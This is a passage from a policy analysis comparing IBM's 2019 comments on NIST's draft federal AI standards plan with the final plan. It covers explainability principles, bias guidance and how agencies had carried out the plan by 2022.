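- **Explanation:** the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- **Meaningful:** the people receiving the explanation can understand it.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached the output.
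- **Knowledge limits:** the system works only in the conditions its designers intended, or when it is confident enough in its output.

The second and third can conflict. A complete account of a network with hundreds of millions of weights would be accurate but useless to a patient, while a sentence the patient understands will leave out nearly everything.

In its comments of 13 October, IBM (2020) broadly supported the principles and made three recommendations. It asked NIST to say more about decisions that people and AI make together. It also asked NIST to sort the audience into providers, owners and users, because the draft used "user" for regulators, developers and auditors as well as for end users. Finally, it wanted the amount of explanation to depend on risk, so that a low-risk application might need none while a loan decision would need a detailed explanation.

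The recommendation about risk is the most useful, because it lets a standards writer ask how much explanation a particular use needs. IBM's case for the first recommendation was weaker. It cited a news report on breast cancer diagnosis, with error rates of 3.5 percent for doctors alone, 7.5 percent for AI alone and 0.1 percent for the two together. Even if those figures are right, they show that doctors and software make different mistakes, not whether an explanation helped anyone.

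IBM also argued that people using AI should not necessarily have to meet a higher standard than people working alone, since humans explain their own decisions badly. That argument is reasonable for one doctor using AI, but a bank can apply the same unexplained model to millions of applicants. IBM suggested that NIST point readers to particular tools and gave the example of AI Explainability 360, a toolkit from IBM's own researchers.

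NIST published the final report in September 2021 and referred readers to it in the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The principles describe what a good explanation should do but contain no test that a system could pass or fail.

### NIST's and ISO's later work on bias

In June 2021 NIST published a draft proposal on identifying and managing bias in AI. The Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology welcomed its attention to social context and to choices developers make before they design anything, but had concerns. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021) objected to what it called a "context-agnostic approach to AI".

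The *Comment of 20 Organizations in Response to NIST SP 1270* (2021) went further and argued that some data cannot be corrected. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will record more crime there, and a model trained on those records will send them back. Developers usually fix a skewed sample by using a more balanced one, but the signatories argued that no unbiased data set on policing exists. This is a serious objection to relying on toolkits like IBM's, because a model could score well on every metric in AI Fairness 360 and still predict where police go rather than where crime happens.

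NIST published the final version, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2022. It is guidance rather than a standard, and it sets no threshold for any metric. It sorts bias into three kinds: systemic bias from institutions and history, statistical bias from data and algorithms, and bias from human thinking. NIST used the same three kinds in its AI Risk Management Framework. In 2025 the White House called for deletions from the framework, but not from the 2022 publication.

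The ISO and IEC project on bias ended in 2021 with a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. In January 2025, IEEE published a full standard from its project on algorithmic bias. The standard sets out a process for finding and managing bias and lets the organisation using it choose the fairness metric.

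## IBM's other proposed edits compared with the final plan

Besides the accountability framework, IBM proposed four edits in July. NIST partly adopted the one on privacy and left out the other three, though the draft already covered much of what IBM wanted from edit 2.

| Edit | IBM's request | Final plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Recommend "practical and outcome-based" standards | No new recommendation, but an existing preference for performance-based requirements stays | Not adopted |
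| 3 | Make new privacy standards and tools supplement the NIST Privacy Framework | They should be "consistent with" the framework | Partly adopted |
| 4 | Publish a catalogue of data and data formats | No catalogue, but three more data repositories in the appendix | Not adopted |
| 5 | Make use cases address fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency | Use cases should cover the implications for people affected | Not adopted |

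### Edit 2: practical, outcome-based standards

In line 475 of the draft, the first item under the recommendation on trustworthiness research, NIST asked agencies to do research to support "technically sound, fit-for-purpose standards". IBM proposed adding an item telling agencies to ensure the development of "practical and outcome-based" standards. These would meet needs for conformance (whether a product follows the standard) and interoperability, while leaving room for innovation and competition.

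An outcome-based standard specifies a result and leaves the method open. For speech recognition, it might set a maximum error rate on a test, whereas a prescriptive standard might require a particular kind of neural network. The error limit would still make sense after engineers replaced that network with something better. But people have to agree on the test first, which makes outcome-based standards hard to write for fairness and explainability, the properties IBM cared about most.

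NIST did not insert the new item. It had less reason to because the draft already listed "a preference for performance-based" requirements over prescriptive ones among the characteristics agencies should look for in a standard. The final plan kept that preference. IBM's item would have gone further by telling agencies to ensure that such standards were written, which agencies can't guarantee because private standards bodies do most of the writing.

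Others shared IBM's interest in interoperability. The industry group ITI asked NIST to make interoperability a separate category in its table of standards areas (*Response to Draft "Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards"*, 2019). Microsoft argued that standards work should serve technical and interoperability goals as well as trust (*Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards*, 2019). NIST kept the same nine categories.

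### Edit 3: the NIST Privacy Framework

The Privacy Framework is voluntary guidance that helps an organisation find and reduce the risks its use of data creates for people. It sorts desirable outcomes under five functions: identify, govern, control, communicate and protect. One outcome under "control" is processing data in ways that limit the identification of individuals, for example by deleting names or replacing them with random codes.

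NIST was still writing the framework in July 2019 and didn't publish version 1.0 until January 2020, so IBM was asking NIST to tie future privacy standards to an unfinished document.

The edit concerned a footnote to the draft's table of standards that inform policy decisions. NIST had cited an IEEE project as an example of privacy work. IEEE-USA (2019) described the project as a standard for managing privacy in systems that collect personal data. IBM acknowledged that IEEE was addressing some aspects of privacy, but wanted further work to "continue to build on" NIST's framework.

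IBM gave no other reason for preferring the framework, but the preference fits its other requests. The framework is voluntary and describes outcomes, much as IBM asked of standards in general in edit 2. A company that sells to many industries would also probably find it cheaper to follow one common framework than several competing privacy standards.

The two sentences are close:

- **IBM's proposal:** "Any additional standards or tools touching on privacy" and useful for developing AI "should supplement the NIST Privacy Framework and not be independent efforts."
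- **Final plan:** "Any additional AI related standards or tools addressing privacy should be consistent with" the framework.

Under NIST's wording, a standards body can write its own privacy standard from scratch, provided the standard does not conflict with the framework. IBM's change of verb would have required the body to start from NIST's framework and add to it. International bodies would have had little reason to accept that requirement, since their members come from many countries and NIST is a U.S. agency. IBM's wording would also have fitted awkwardly with Circular A-119, under which agencies are to prefer voluntary consensus standards to the government's own.

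In the same footnote, NIST replaced the IEEE project with three ISO/IEC standards. IBM had not asked for this, but Microsoft had asked NIST to add two of the three, ISO/IEC 27018 (personal data in public clouds) and ISO/IEC 27701 (managing privacy information).

### Edit 4: a catalogue of data and data formats

NIST's draft recommended making federal data easier to find and use, so that more people could train and use AI. For this passage (line 500), IBM proposed a public catalogue of the data and data formats that government and industry already used. It thought this baseline would be "of tremendous value for US industry".

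If one agency writes dates with the day first and another with the month first, a developer has to convert one set before combining them. A catalogue of formats would help someone drafting a standard format see which ones people already use, and how widely.

NIST did not add a catalogue to the final plan, and it narrowed the recommendation to data "authorized for public use", particularly data related to standards development. The list of data repositories in the appendix of tools grew from eight to eleven, adding Google's data sets, the data-sharing site Kaggle and Amazon's registry of open data. These may help someone looking for training data, but they are not an inventory of the formats used across sectors.

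Part of what IBM requested already existed. NIST described Data.gov in the final plan's appendix as a catalogue of more than 250,000 government data sets. A January 2019 law also required agencies to keep inventories of their data and the General Services Administration (GSA) to maintain a public catalogue. NIST noted in the plan that other sections of the executive order also dealt with data for AI.

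The industry half would have been harder, because companies often regard their data as a trade secret. In its comments on the draft, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2019) asked for respect for proprietary data and intellectual property when developing data standards. Microsoft suggested standardising descriptions of data sets but not the data sets themselves, which might have economic value for their owners. IBM did not explain how NIST would persuade companies to take part.

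In another copy of the *Comment Template*, Ponikvar (2019) made a smaller request, asking NIST to add "data formats" to a footnote listing the subjects of data standards. NIST added data accessibility instead. It mentioned data formats elsewhere, as an example of existing standards that also apply to AI, but Microsoft had suggested that example.

### Edit 5: trust in use cases

A use case describes a particular application of AI, such as software that helps a bank decide on loans. NIST wanted use cases to include the standards and guides that people relied on when deciding whether to deploy the system. NIST added in the draft that a use case needed explicit information about "the parameters of use" to be of real value.

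IBM objected that the draft had left out the main dimensions of trustworthy AI, and wanted documentation to address fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency. NIST instead changed the passage in the final plan so that a use case also has to cover the "practical implications of such uses for persons who may be affected".

For the loan software, IBM's version would call for discussing how approval rates differ between groups and whether the bank can explain a refusal, while NIST's would call for discussing what happens to the applicants. A thorough writer would probably discuss many of the same things under either version, but a bank could satisfy NIST's wording by noting that some applicants will not get a loan, without measuring whether the software treats groups differently. NIST's wording is broader in some respects, though, since it could include a loss of privacy or a job,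 which IBM's four properties might miss.

Ryan Day, Ashlock and Jasmeen Bowmaster, who were among several GSA staff commenting on the draft, made points related to IBM's on fairness and transparency. Day noted that "fairness" occurred only once and asked whether standards should address it more robustly. Bowmaster wanted a strong emphasis on what algorithmic transparency means. NIST still did not use the word "fairness" in the main text of the final plan.

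### Tracing a change to a commenter

NIST published the 43 submissions on the draft, but its list gives only names and dates, not replies. The final plan has an appendix on how NIST consulted people, but it doesn't explain why NIST accepted or rejected particular suggestions. Agencies that write binding regulations normally have to answer significant comments, and ISO's comment form has a column for the committee's decision, which NIST's template lacked. Anyone tracing IBM's influence therefore has to compare its proposed edits with the final plan.

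Some matches between the comments and the final plan leave little doubt that NIST adopted the commenters' suggestions. Ponikvar asked for a new step in the instructions to agencies: "Identify the appropriate level of engagement: see section 2(B)." NIST inserted that sentence word for word, in the place Ponikvar requested. Bowmaster wanted clear definitions to "facilitate uniformity across the board in vocabulary and nomenclature", and the final plan uses the same phrase. Another GSA commenter asked NIST to list an IEEE project on emulated empathy, and NIST listed it.

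NIST also took text from industry without credit. Tim Day (2019) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that global cooperation would provide consistent "rules of the road" to enable competition, prevent trade barriers and let innovation flourish. The final plan contains the same wording, along with most of a sentence from Microsoft about the many kinds of organisation that develop standards. It also includes a slightly altered version of SIIA's suggestion that auditing tools should work across sectors while addressing the risks of particular ones.

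By this measure, edit 3 is the IBM proposal most likely to have changed the plan. The new sentence is in the footnote IBM named, begins much like IBM's proposed sentence, and refers to a framework that the draft's footnote had not mentioned. Microsoft, ITI, SIIA, the Chamber and the GSA staff did not ask for it. IBM is probably the source, but this is not certain because NIST had many other submissions and also took comments from federal agencies.

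NIST might have added the reference to the framework even without IBM's comments. Its draft footnote already described privacy in terms of "potential problems individuals could experience" from data processing, and NIST used almost the same words to explain privacy risk in version 1.0 of the framework. Its staff were evidently drawing on their privacy work before IBM commented on the draft.

It is equally hard to say why NIST left something out. It may have disagreed with IBM, thought the draft already covered the point, or run out of time. One clue is that the draft and the final plan both have 18 recommended actions, although NIST rewrote many of them and appears to have moved one to a different heading. Edits 1, 2 and 4 asked for an additional action, while edits 3 and 5 only asked for a sentence in the explanatory text.

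Others also asked for new commitments. Ferguson (2019), in Kaiser Permanente's *Comment Template*, proposed several additions to the recommendations, including a lead office for AI standards in each major agency. ITI wanted a federal board to coordinate standards work. NIST adopted neither proposal, although it added two software projects and a report on managing AI development that ITI had suggested for the appendices. NIST seems to have been much more willing to accept references and wording than new work for agencies, so the failure of three of IBM's edits is weak evidence of its opinion of IBM.

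### Credit in the plan and IBM's claim

NIST credited two respondents to the RFI. It quoted the Center for Data Innovation at length on why AI needs standards, and it reproduced two passages from IEEE's response about making standards processes fast and open enough for AI. Both credits were already in the draft, with links to the submissions. NIST did not quote IBM, though it named the company in the appendix of tools.

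IBM's praise for how NIST integrated its input is weak evidence of influence, because companies often thank an agency before asking it for more. ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small software companies, likewise wrote in *Comments of ACT* (2019) that the draft incorporated many of its proposals. Both claims can be true, since respondents had asked for many of the same things.

Credit is also a poor measure of influence. NIST put the Center for Data Innovation's text in a box headed "One Perspective on AI Technical Standards", without committing itself to that perspective, but used the Chamber's wording uncredited as its own view. NIST may therefore have followed IBM's June response without quoting it, though IBM's letter does not show that it did.

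### What agencies had done by 2022

A House committee asked the Department of Commerce to report on how it had carried out the plan. NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated 1 March 2022, goes through the four groups of recommendations.

The plan's call for coordination between agencies had the clearest result. A White House subcommittee created the post of federal AI standards coordinator, as the plan had recommended, and chose Elham Tabassi of NIST, who had been the contact for the 2019 RFI. A working group of agencies followed in April 2021. The plan had also called for a career path for federal staff who work on standards, but in 2022 NIST was still developing a job category for AI with the Office of Personnel Management.

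NIST had begun research on trustworthy AI, covering explainability, bias, security and users' trust, and had published several reports. It cited its workshops as partnerships, along with research institutes that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded with other agencies and companies. NSF was also funding fairness research with Amazon.

The international work is harder to credit to the plan. NIST listed US support for the OECD's AI principles among the actions taken, but OECD members had adopted those principles in May 2019, before NIST published the draft. The United States did later help found the Global Partnership on AI and agree with Britain to cooperate on AI research. A study of China's role in standards bodies had not yet begun.

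NIST was reporting on its own plan and mostly listed activities, so it is difficult to tell how much federal standards work had improved. In reply to a questionnaire from the coordinator, nearly all agencies said AI was relevant to their work, but their direct participation in AI standards was "minimal". Some wanted to do more but lacked the resources.

The questionnaire is also relevant to edit 4. Several agencies still named the formatting, archiving and availability of large data sets among their common needs, almost three years after IBM raised the problem. NIST had held a workshop in May 2021 on sharing federal data securely, and the National Institutes of Health was working to make biomedical data easier to use for AI. But NIST reported no catalogue of data formats like the one IBM had proposed.
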